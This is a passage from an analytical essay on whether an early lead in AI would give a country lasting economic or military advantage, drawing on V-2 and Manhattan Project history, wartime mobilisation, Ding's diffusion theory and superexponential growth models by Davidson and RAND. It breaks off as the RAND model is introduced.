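The V-2 carried a one-ton warhead and came down faster than sound, so the Allies could not shoot it down. Germany built about 6,000 and fired as many as 3,225 in combat, mostly at London and Antwerp, according to *A4*, a short history of the missile. It puts the cost of the programme at no less than $2 billion in 1944 dollars, about what the United States spent on the atomic bomb. That is roughly $620,000 for each rocket fired in combat, although building one cost only about $18,000. Such estimates are rough, and Histclo's *World War II German V-2 Program* cites a combined cost for the V-2 and the V-1 flying bomb that is 50% higher than that of the American bomb.

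V-2s killed about 5,000 Allied civilians and soldiers, according to the historian Michael Neufeld in The National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), though some estimates are as high as 9,000. Producing the rockets may have killed more people than the attacks did. Neufeld's *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor* (2020) attributes at least 10,000 deaths to the V-2 programme at Mittelbau-Dora, the concentration camp whose prisoners dug the underground factory and assembled the rockets there.

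The Allies dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the air war against Germany, according to the American bombing survey republished by Air University. Together, all the V-2s fired in combat carried about one eight-hundredth of that weight.

Neufeld thinks the V-2 came too early, though people sometimes say it would have changed the war if it had come sooner. Ballistic missiles became strategic weapons only when they had nuclear warheads, bigger engines and much better guidance. Until then, they were an extraordinarily expensive way to drop a one-ton bomb on a city. Even ten times as many V-2s would have delivered little more than 1 per cent of the Allied bomb tonnage. Neufeld says Germany should have spent the money on conventional aircraft, though by late 1944 it did not have enough fuel for the aircraft it already had.

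After the war, American and Soviet engineers used the V-2 as a starting point for their own missiles. Neufeld estimates that the V-2 brought the intercontinental ballistic missile forward by as much as a decade. The breakthrough did eventually affect the military balance, but it benefited two countries that had fought against Germany.

Germany's experience is only weak evidence that breakthroughs can't win wars, because the losing side has the most reason to gamble on them. According to a history published by the U.S. Department of Defense, Hitler ordered a range of experimental weapons in 1942 after realising that the Axis would lose a two-front war of attrition. They would have had to make up for a huge material disadvantage, a harder test than most technologies face.

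### Production and attrition

The size of that disadvantage is clear from the number of aircraft each country built, in thousands:

| | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47.8 | 86.0 | 96.3 |
| Soviet Union | 25.4 | 34.9 | 40.3 |
| Britain | 23.7 | 26.3 | 26.5 |
| Germany | 15.4 | 24.8 | 39.8 |
| Japan | 8.9 | 16.7 | 28.2 |

The three Allies built four times as many aircraft as Germany and Japan in 1942 and 2.4 times as many in 1944. The 1944 ratio understates the Allied advantage because many American aircraft were large four-engined bombers.

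Richard Overy argues in *Why the Allies Won* (1995) that industrial capacity gave the Allies a chance to win, but that winning also depended on organisation, leadership and the will to keep fighting. In 1942 Germany had more than three times as much steel as the Soviet Union, yet the Soviet Union built far more aircraft and more than twice as many tanks. It did so by making a few simple designs in enormous plants and leaving very little for civilians.

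In *How the War Was Won* (2015), Phillips Payson O'Brien argues that even the most famous tank battles destroyed only a small part of what Germany was making, because tanks made up well under a tenth of German weapons production and aircraft made up several times that share. Allied air and sea power destroyed much more. It cut off fuel and raw materials before production began, damaged factories, and sank or wrecked finished equipment on its way to the front. For example, German synthetic fuel output fell from a peak of 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 by September 1944, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Most of the 39,800 aircraft that Germany built that year were of little use without fuel or trained pilots.

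Ultra fits O'Brien's account quite well, because its best results came from helping to save Allied ships and sink Axis supplies. It made the Allies' material advantage more effective. The V-2 used up German labour and materials while destroying very little on the Allied side.

### How mobilisation worked

A country with a large economy can still be slow to produce weapons. Military spending in the United States rose from about 2 per cent of national output in 1940 to 42 per cent by 1943, according to figures in Mark Harrison's *The Economics of World War II* (1998). The government achieved this by changing who bought goods and who was allowed to make them.

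The government became the main customer for much of heavy industry. It usually promised to cover contractors' costs and pay them a fee, and it paid for most of the new factories itself, so companies did not have to predict demand for tanks.

It also set numerical targets. In January 1942 President Roosevelt called for 60,000 aircraft that year and 125,000 the next. Industry missed both targets by a wide margin, and government economists warned during 1942 that the economy could not deliver the whole programme. A single decision-maker can choose an impossible goal, but these targets let everyone know what the goal was and how far they were from meeting it.

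The American government decided where steel, copper and aluminium went. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which took full effect in 1943, the armed services and other agencies submitted their needs for these metals every quarter. The War Production Board divided up the supply, and each agency passed its share down to its contractors and their suppliers. The government had less control over labour. Draft boards could exempt men in essential jobs, but unlike Britain, the United States never conscripted civilians into factories. Germany relied heavily on coercion. Neufeld counts seven million foreign workers there in 1944, almost all of them forced labourers.

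Finally, the government stopped much civilian production. American companies made more than three million cars in 1941 but hardly any between February 1942 and the end of the war. A manufacturer that wanted to keep making cars could not get the steel. It also had little to fear from complying, since its competitors had stopped too.

### The Manhattan Project as an organisation

The Manhattan Project also depended on industrial mobilisation. It cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. More than 80 per cent of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the industrial sites that produced uranium and plutonium. The physicists' laboratory at Los Alamos, the best-known part of the project, accounted for only about 4 per cent, according to figures in Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998).

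The army could get almost anything it needed. When copper was too scarce for the magnets at Oak Ridge, it borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury. It paid for several methods of making bomb fuel at once, because nobody knew which would work. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes how army engineers built towns in under two years, while a counterintelligence section vetted workers and watched the sites.

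In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Joseph Martin and Marta Halina warn against using the project as a model for AI. They point out that physicists had worked out most of the necessary science before the project began in 1942, so the remaining problem was difficult but clear. The project also drew on scientists who had fled Europe, and everyone involved feared that Germany might build a bomb first. In *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025), Burnham and Fixler likewise attribute the bomb to decades of open science rather than three years of frantic work.

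Martin and Halina's warning about the science applies less strongly now than it did in 2019. There is still no good theory of intelligence, but AI developers have found that more computing power and data usually produce a more capable system. A government could now pay to scale up a known method, which it could not have done with confidence when they were writing.

### Who pays for AI, and who decides what it is for

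Private companies pay for most AI development. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent from 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Amazon and Alphabet have since increased their planned spending.

That is a little over 2 per cent of American GDP, although some of the money is spent abroad or on things other than AI. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of GDP in its most expensive year. Martin and Halina doubted that anyone but a wealthy state, probably at war, would spend on that scale, but four companies have now spent well above it in peacetime. AI is still a small part of the economy compared with the war effort, which took 42 per cent of American output in 1943.

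The companies have to persuade investors that the spending will pay off. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, reports growing doubts that it will. Bego thinks companies might turn from the most advanced models to cheaper ones if investors lost confidence. Military money could not easily replace the lost investment. She cites one estimate that venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025. That was more than double the total for 2024, but about 1 per cent of what the four big companies plan to spend in 2026.

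No single authority decides how AI computing is used. In 1943 an official could send aluminium to a bomber factory, whereas a company that buys access to an AI model can use it for fraud detection or advertising, or stop using it. This freedom lets people discover uses that no planner would have thought of, but it also means a government can't assume that a new capability will be used first where it matters most strategically.

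### Whether anyone can see the goal

Martin and Halina, like Narayanan and Kapoor, think AGI would be much harder to recognise than an atomic explosion. They compare the problem to researchers' long arguments over which animals count as intelligent.

Smaller goals are easier to define, but people often measure activity when they want results. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper end, each release therefore took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

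One likely reason is that writing code is only part of making software. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find someone who wants it. Roosevelt's planners had an easier task in this respect, because a finished bomber was close to what they wanted and the air force was certain to take it.

### How secret the knowledge is

Earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that too many people work on AI for companies to keep secrets. Bletchley's thousands of staff kept their work secret from Germany throughout the war and from the public until the 1970s, though a Soviet agent there was passing decrypts to Moscow in 1943. Wartime governments could punish people who talked and prevent scientists from publishing or leaving for a competitor.

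Most of the basic knowledge behind AI is already public. According to CSIS, developers work from known mathematics and designs, and compete on data, chips and refinements. The most valuable secrets are the weights of the best models and the details of how companies train them. These secrets could give a company a real lead, but its staff can take much of what they know to another company.

Keeping a capability secret can also limit its use. Before attacking an Axis supply ship that Ultra had located, the British had to send an aircraft or submarine to "find" it, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack. Hinsley says the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25. A country that could use AI to break into a rival's military computers would have a similar problem. Each attack might show the rival which weakness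 to repair, so the country might save the capability for a crisis and get little from it until then.

### Who has to change their work, and how fast use grows

Ultra took thousands of people to produce but relatively few to use. Even those few, commanders and their intelligence staffs, took months to learn to handle the decrypts well. A general-purpose AI system is useful to an economy only if millions of people change how they work, and in peacetime no government can order them to.

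Business use of AI has grown steadily. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) show that the share answering yes to the same question rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would take more than four and a half years to reach 50 per cent. This is not a forecast, because adoption often speeds up. The measure also counts a small shop and a bank equally.

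Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Managers are evidently adopting agents faster than they are learning to profit from them, although some of the benefit may take more than a year to appear or may go to customers as lower prices.

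By comparison, the military share of American output rose from 11 per cent in 1941 to 42 per cent two years later. No voluntary process has changed an economy that quickly, and the wartime government did not wait for companies to be convinced. The adoption figures above are therefore good evidence of what happens when people choose for themselves, but much weaker evidence of how fast AI would spread if a government mandated it.

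### Official moves towards mobilisation

In January 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, borrowed the language of the war in its new AI strategy, demanding a "wartime approach" to removing bureaucratic obstacles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* describes seven "pace-setting projects" in the strategy. One pairs elite military units with technology developers, another brings AI agents into battle planning, and a third, GenAI.mil, is meant to let staff across the department experiment with AI. Every military department and command had 30 days to propose at least three projects of its own. A board meets monthly to waive any rule that isn't required by law, and the department wants new commercial models in use within 30 days.

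This resembles mobilisation in one way, because soldiers and officials have to adopt AI whether or not they want to. But it applies only to the department's own staff and contractors. It doesn't stop AI companies from serving civilian customers or control whom chipmakers supply.

The institute worries most about enforcement, since offices that have long guarded their data may continue to do so. It also warns that sharing data widely gives spies more to steal, and that the department could become dependent on a few companies. The V-2 is also a reason to worry about haste, because Neufeld says Germany pushed it into production too early and ended up with thousands of unreliable rockets.

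China's armed forces are also buying AI widely. The institute cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 Chinese military contract notices from 2023 and 2024, which found that state-owned companies still dominate but that many newer suppliers are winning work. The contracts provide little evidence of whether Chinese units can use what they have bought.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is closer to a national research project. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The mission covers science in general, and Congress would have to approve any new money for it.

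In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. It also wanted the government to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. This rating, a mild version of the wartime controls on steel, would oblige companies to fill those orders before others.

Such a project would need the government mainly for its power to combine resources, and less for its money. Suppose that four American developers each have a quarter of the country's AI chips, and that the computing available to the largest project grows fourfold every year. Combining all the chips in one project would immediately give it four times the computing of any single developer, equal to a year's growth. But the government could do this only once, and China could respond by combining its own developers' chips. If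 both countries gained a year, the lead would be unchanged, and each country would have fewer independent teams to notice mistakes.

### If a government tried to repeat 1942

A government might be able to deploy AI faster than its slow growth in business suggests. A car factory needs new tools and retrained workers before it can make bombers, but a data centre can switch from serving customers to running military research within days, because the same chips do both. If a company used 60 per cent of its chips for customers and 10 per cent for military work, moving the customer chips to military work would increase its military computing sevenfold.

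Some of this work would be delayed, because secret data needs secure buildings and staff with clearances, which take months to arrange. The company would also lose the customers whose payments help cover the cost of its chips, so the government would have to pay instead, as it did for car makers in 1942. But a government could probably use a new capability for cyberattacks, or to speed up AI research, before a rival six months behind had caught up. This is the strongest reply to people who expect AI to spread too slowly for any milestone to matter.

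Factories would take longer. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941, finished only a few dozen aircraft by the end of 1942, and reached full speed in 1944, when it made about one bomber an hour. Drones are much simpler to build than bombers. Ukraine increased production from a few thousand in 2022 to about two million in 2024, according to its government, largely by using commercial parts. Two years is quick for a new industry, but four times as long as a six-month lead in AI.

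The United States also had advantages in 1942 that it lacks now. It was the world's largest manufacturer, and as recently as 1940 it had about eight million unemployed people. Today China accounts for nearly 30 per cent of world manufacturing and the United States for about 17 per cent, and many of the parts in Ukraine's drones come from China. If an AI milestone led to a contest to build weapons, China could expand production more easily, even if an American company had reached the milestone first. An American government that expected such a contest would have a reason to use its lead early, while software still mattered more than manufacturing capacity.

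## Industrial revolutions: whether the inventing country gained the most

In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, and the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. Yet the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy, and Germany never did. Jeffrey Ding, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor draw on, discusses this case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rise by putting new technologies to wide use, and that inventing them first matters much less.

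If Ding is right, a country that reaches an AI milestone six months before its rival gains little economically from the lead. The capability could still transform the world, since his argument is only about who benefits.

### Two ways to profit from a new technology

Ding calls the view he opposes the leading-sector theory. It holds that a country gets ahead by monopolising innovation in a new, fast-growing industry, as Britain supposedly did with cotton textiles. His own theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in most industries but raise productivity only after long adaptation. A country gets ahead by spreading such a technology through its economy faster than its rivals do. (By "diffusion" Ding means this spread into use, not the spread of know-how to other countries.)

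In ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, a podcast interview by a Brussels think tank, Ding listed four differences between the theories:

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Almost at once | After decades |
| What the winner does best | Inventing, or selling the invention first | Adopting |
| Where productivity rises | In one or two new industries | In many industries |
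| Which institutions matter most | Elite research, and protection against leaks | Training that gives many people ordinary engineering skills |

Factories took a long time to benefit from electricity because they had to be laid out differently. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts. Owners first used electric motors to drive groups of machines, which left most of the old layout in place. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work required. Ding estimates that the electric dynamo took about four decades to broadly improve American productivity.

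Every industry had to make changes of this kind for itself. A few brilliant inventors couldn't make them all, so a country needed competent engineers in thousands of ordinary firms.

### Britain, about 1780 to 1840

British inventors produced the spinning jenny and the water frame, two cotton-spinning machines, in the 1760s. Industrial output and productivity did not start rising dramatically until decades later, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a favourable review of Ding's book. Ding attributes the rise to the spread of iron machinery and factories through many industries. He thinks Britain managed this better than France or the Netherlands because it had more people with a working knowledge of mechanics. Some of them learned it at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes.

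Ding also considers the explanation that Britain simply had cheap coal. He replies that the Netherlands also had cheap access to coal by the time iron machinery took off.

Britain led in both invention and adoption, so this case does little to separate the two theories. The delay is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even a fast-growing leading sector would take decades to show up in national figures. An industry that starts at 1 per cent of an economy and grows 8 per cent a year faster than everything else needs 30 years to reach about 9 per cent.

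The breadth of the improvement is a better test, but economic historians disagree about how broad it was. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley attributed most of the early growth in industrial productivity to a few industries such as cotton. Peter Temin argued from trade records that a wide range of British manufactures must have been improving, since Britain exported so many of them.

### The United States and Germany, 1870 to 1913

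The theories differ here on which country gained the most. The United States overtook Britain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. Germany never did, even though German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes.

In Ding's account, Americans turned ideas from German chemistry into a general engineering subject. Universities such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology taught processes like crystallisation that were useful in many kinds of factory, and their graduates applied them in oil refining and food preservation as well as dye-making.

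Machine tools, which cut and shape metal precisely, are probably more important to Ding's case. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews to which Ding replied, describes the spread of these tools as "unsexy but vital". With good machine tools, a factory could make parts so nearly identical that workers could assemble them without filing each one to fit. American manufacturers applied the method to guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and cars.

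The dates also point to machine tools. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, so a delay of four decades puts the main gains from electricity in the 1920s, after the United States had already passed Britain. MIT began its chemical engineering course only in 1888, too late for its graduates to have changed the whole economy by 1913. American armouries were already using machine tools to make interchangeable parts before the Civil War.

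This is Ding's best evidence that leadership in a new science is not enough. It is less conclusive on why the United States won. The country also had a huge domestic market, which made mass production profitable, and the economic historian Gavin Wright has stressed its abundant minerals. A wide base of engineers may have helped Americans exploit these advantages without being the main reason for their success.

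### Japan and the United States in the 1980s and 1990s

By the 1980s Japanese companies excelled in consumer electronics, semiconductors and computer hardware, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power. The leading-sector theory supported that expectation. Ding argues that it didn't happen because American firms spread computers more widely through the economy, helped by a larger supply of software engineers and computer scientists. American productivity then grew quickly in the 1990s.

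Two of the reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, point out that a failed prediction is valuable evidence. But Japan had other reasons to fall short of the United States. Another reviewer, David Kang, thinks it never had enough people. With about half the American population, Japan would have needed about twice the output per person to match total American output.

Ding replied that he is interested in a combination of size and efficiency, and that Japan's challenge was real. In the first half of the 1990s, Japan's output per head peaked at around 85 per cent of the American figure, and its total output reached 71 per cent.

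These two figures must use different measures. A country with half the people and 85 per cent of the output per head has an economy a little over 40 per cent as large. The 71 per cent reflects exchange rates in the mid-1990s, when the yen was extremely strong. After adjusting for prices, Japan was much further behind than Ding's reply suggests, so Kang's argument is stronger on this point.

Kang also blames Japan's reluctance to reform. Japan's economy grew by just under 1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2019. At 3 per cent a year, it would have been more than three-quarters larger by 2019 than it actually was. Faster adoption of computers could have supplied some of the extra growth, but so could better banking policy after share and property prices crashed.

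According to China Leadership Monitor, a third explanation is popular among people who think breakthroughs matter most: Japan never made the radical advances in computing. If so, Japan led in the wrong sectors, and its case doesn't refute the leading-sector theory. This defence is a little too convenient, because it lets people choose the leading sector after they know which country won.

### The statistical test

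Ding also compared a larger group of countries and found that those with a wider base of software engineering skills made more use of computers, as his theory predicts.

The comparison is useful because it includes countries that aren't great powers, but it tests only the link from skills to adoption, not whether wider adoption makes a country a leading power. Adoption could also be partly the cause of the skills, since companies that buy a lot of computers create jobs for programmers, and students then choose computing courses.

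### Armed forces

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, argue that a pattern similar to the one in Ding's theory also appears in armies. The theory might not have applied there, because an army is smaller than an economy and can order its members to change how they work. They think scholars have paid too much attention to narrow inventions, such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, and too little to steam, electricity and computers. From the case of electricity, they conclude that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces broadly and after a delay, and that the countries that benefit most have strong civilian industries in the same technology.

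Electricity had no single military milestone, and someone counting electrical weapons in 1900 would have missed most of its military effects. Armies used the telegraph in the 1850s, navies used radio in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to 1905, and radar helped Britain win its air battle against Germany in 1940. Some of the largest effects were indirect. Smelting aluminium takes a great deal of electricity, and American hydroelectric dams helped supply it for the bombers of the Second World War. They also powered the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made fuel for the atomic bomb.

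The first mover did gain from undersea telegraph cables. British companies laid the first successful ones in the 1850s and still owned more than half of the world's network in 1908. Within hours of Britain's entry into the First World War, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to rely on radio and on other countries' cables, which gave British codebreakers access to its messages. One was the Zimmermann telegram of January 1917, which proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States and helped bring the Americans into the war.

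Britain kept its lead in undersea telegraph cables for more than half a century because a cable network was expensive to copy and more useful to customers if it already reached many places. British firms also dominated the trade in gutta-percha, the natural latex that insulated the cables. A lead in AI could last for similar reasons if it depended on data centres that rivals couldn't afford or chips they couldn't buy, but it would be much easier to lose if it depended on a clever training method.

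Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory gives a more general account of when military leads last. It identifies two obstacles to adopting an innovation: money and organisational upheaval. Expensive innovations that fit existing habits favour rich, established powers, which can pay for them and have no reason to resist, while cheap but disruptive ones favour newcomers. Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but carrier warfare was both expensive and disruptive, so few navies mastered it, and the United States has kept its lead since the Second World War.

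AI could fall into either of the first two groups. If the best military systems need enormous computing power, they will mostly strengthen countries that are already strong. If cheap swarms of drones make large ships and tanks look obsolete, the leading armed forces have the most to lose, and they may find it hardest to change. Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that officials struggle to justify upheaval in a force that believes it is already ahead.

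Ding and Horowitz both treat adoption as the hard part, but they disagree about what limits it. Ding emphasises the supply of skills across an economy, which takes decades to build. Horowitz emphasises obstacles that are mostly inside one organisation, and a determined government can sometimes remove these quickly by spending more or replacing the people in charge. A short lead is therefore more likely to matter militarily than economically.

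### Whether the pattern should hold for AI

Ding dates the current general-purpose technology to 2012, when a system called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and persuaded researchers that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, worked better than older methods. If past trends hold, he doesn't expect a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI fastest. He thinks the United States is well placed to adopt it fastest. By one of his measures, 159 American universities meet a low minimum standard for training AI engineers, compared with 29 in China. That count leaves out how many engineers each university trains.

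This forecast is based on three historical cases. Ding told ECIPE that he studied them to find lessons for AI, and that the evidence kept pointing towards diffusion. Developing a theory from cases this way is sensible, but the same cases can't then test it independently. The United States also won in two of the three, so anything else unusual about it could be part of the explanation.

The theory is also easier to apply in hindsight than to use for prediction. Wei and Solingen ask which institutions make a country good at adoption. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify them and that they have ranged from night lectures to computer science degrees, but he says they all served to broaden engineering knowledge and make it more systematic. The risk is that analysts will conclude that any country that adopted a technology widely must have had the right kind of training.

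Drezner raises a similar problem about the technologies themselves, which people may not recognize as general-purpose until decades later. Ding answers that researchers can get early clues from patents, for example by counting how many different fields mention a technology. AI would probably pass that test. Drezner also complains that the book leaves out politics, although adopting a technology creates losers who may try to stop it. Ding agrees that the politics needs more study.

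### Productivity and military power

Ding chose productivity because he thinks countries achieve economic leadership first and then turn it into military and political influence, which can take a long time. The United States had passed Britain in productivity by 1914, but its army had only about 100,000 soldiers that year. The Soviet Union became a military superpower even though its output per head was only about a third of the American level.

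An inventing country's narrow lead can also matter in war, even if it does little for productivity. In 1913 a German company, BASF, opened the first plant to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. When the British blockade cut off nitrate from Chile a year later, this process and others let Germany keep making explosives. If the plant had opened in 1916, Germany would probably have had to ration shells or fertiliser more severely. The chemical industry helped Germany fight for four years, though it didn't make Germany the leading economy.

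The choice of measure also affects the comparison with China. Kang points out that China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per head to match the United States in total output. Ding prefers a measure from the political scientist Michael Beckley, which multiplies total output by output per head to allow for the cost of supporting and policing a large population. On that measure, China would have only a quarter of American power when its total output matched America's. Total output is probably a better guide to how many missiles a country could build in a long war, while Beckley's measure is probably a better guide to how much it can spare for them in peacetime.

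### A technology that helps with its own adoption

None of the earlier technologies could carry out its own adoption. People had to learn how to redesign factories around electric motors, one industry at a time. An AI system might write the software that connects it to a company's records, work out a new routine for the staff and train them in it. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is unique in this respect, because it could drive its own spread by replacing workers. Ding doesn't address this question in his reply to the reviewers, though it is probably the most important one for applying his theory to AI.

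Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry needs 20 years to reorganise around a new technology. It spends eight years on engineering and training, then five on new buildings and equipment, then seven on persuading managers, workers and regulators. If AI did the engineering and training eight times as fast, the total would fall to 13 years, which is a big improvement, but most of the delay would remain.

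The effect on rivalry between countries could be larger. Suppose a second country has fewer engineers and needs 12 years for the same engineering and training, four more than the first. If both countries have AI that speeds up this work eightfold, the first takes 1 year and the second takes 1.5, so the gap shrinks to six months. The wide base of skills that Ding regards as decisive would then give the first country very little advantage.

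If only the first country has such AI, the gap grows from four years to 11. Invention would matter again, because the inventor would also be the fastest adopter. But the second country wouldn't have to wait 12 years if it could buy, copy or build an equally good system. If it got one after two years, it would finish 3.5 years after the start, 2.5 years behind the first country, even if it had done nothing before then.

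In this example, the inventor's advantage depends mainly on how long it can keep the technology to itself. Ding cites Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2015), who found that new technologies were spreading between countries faster than before, while the gap between leading firms and other firms in the same country was widening. If AI follows the same pattern, rivals will soon have comparable systems, but getting each country's slower firms to adopt them will be harder.

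## Economic models of a first mover's lead

During the industrial revolutions, economies grew too slowly for a six-month technological lead to make one country much richer than another. A short lead in AI becomes lasting economic dominance only in models where growth becomes far faster or where the leader's advantage helps it extend its lead.

### What a half-year lag is worth

Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, but one is half a year behind. The follower's output today equals the leader's output six months ago, so the leader is ahead by the amount it grew in those six months. At 3 per cent annual growth, that lead is about 1.5 per cent, and it stays at that percentage for as long as growth continues at the same rate.

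Now suppose that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that when output doubles, the growth rate doubles too. This is a form of superexponential growth, which means growth whose percentage rate itself rises over time. In symbols, output Y grows by aY² a year, where a is a constant. The solution is Y = 1/(a(T − t)), where t is the date and T is the date at which output would become infinite. A follower d years behind has output of 1/(a(T − t + d)), so dividing one by the other gives:

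leader's output ÷ follower's output = 1 + d/(T − t)

The lag stays the same, but the ratio keeps rising as T approaches. For a lag of half a year:

| Time left until T | Leader's annual growth rate at that moment | Leader's output ÷ follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 200% | 2 |
| 0.05 years (18 days) | 2,000% | 11 |
| 0.005 years (under 2 days) | nearly 20,000% | 99 |

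The leader produces 99 per cent of the two countries' combined output only when its economy is doubling in less than a day. No real economy can grow that fast, because building more factories, power stations and robots takes time.

The effect of a lag depends on how fast output can grow. If output can double at most once a year, a half-year lead gives the leader at most 1.4 times the follower's output. If output can double every month, the leader doubles six times during the lag and the ratio reaches 64. Doubling about every four weeks would bring it to 99. When both economies reach the limits of technology and stop growing, the follower catches up and the ratio returns to 1. A short lag could therefore produce a very large but temporary economic gap, unless the leader uses that gap to gain something permanent.

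### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone. He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves out military responses, including nuclear deterrence.

He mainly argues that AGI would let a country turn output into more labour by building more computers and robots, and that this labour would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. He uses the same curve as above, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant. On this curve, a bigger economy grows faster, and if the countries neither trade nor copy one another, the biggest ends up with more than 99 per cent of world output.

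In this equation, a difference in size works like a time lag. If the larger of two economies would reach infinite output in 20 years, one half its size would take 40. Starting twice as large is therefore worth a 20-year lead, and reaching AGI six months earlier adds very little to that. On this argument, a country has good reason to care about its size when superexponential growth begins, but much less reason to care about winning a close race to the milestone.

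A country needs a larger economy to outgrow the rest of the world if other countries trade with one another. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the others would together form a larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies together already produce more than that. He thinks the United States might get there alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73 per cent. But Britain's rise is only one case, and it took much longer than a lead in AI is likely to last.

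No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on firms in many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third of its previous level in every country. The leader could accept that loss if its economy were doubling every few weeks, or it could reduce trade gradually.

He finds technology diffusion the hardest objection to answer. The leader has to discover new technologies, while everyone else can copy them. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell abroad. For example, an American AI system might show German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so most of the new robots would be too, and they would build the next generation there.

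The American government could ban such sales, but it would give up the revenue and might lose customers to China. Davidson therefore thinks that a country could outgrow the world only if it had more than half of world output, accepted lower growth for a while, and made a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is a bloc of the United States and its allies extending today's export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power might also make such an effort.

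These conditions partly conflict. A country that sells AI services to the whole world has a better chance of reaching half of world output, but those sales would also spread its technology. A bloc that already has half doesn't face this problem, although its members might worry that some of them would later be left behind. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the bloc together.

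Davidson also argues that a leading country could claim unclaimed resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would be far richer than any country on Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of the solar system's resources. But even a proportional share could make a temporary lead permanent. A country that claimed 90 per cent of the available energy while it briefly produced 90 per cent of world output would keep that advantage after its rivals caught up in technology.

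Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. In his example, the company buys $1 trillion of machines and buildings and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. Everyone else owns roughly $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake them, the company would need to double its capital every month, which would give it $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that the company's chances were better than this suggests, because it would have more powerful AI by the time the nine months began.

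### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Davidson discusses imitation but leaves it out of his growth equation. Sytsma's RAND study, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), models imitation and self-reinforcement together. Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a lead that keeps widening until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance, but leaves open whether such a lead would also bring political or military dominance.

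The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology (x), in how widely they deploy AI (z), in hardware (h) and in income (y). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year by these amounts:

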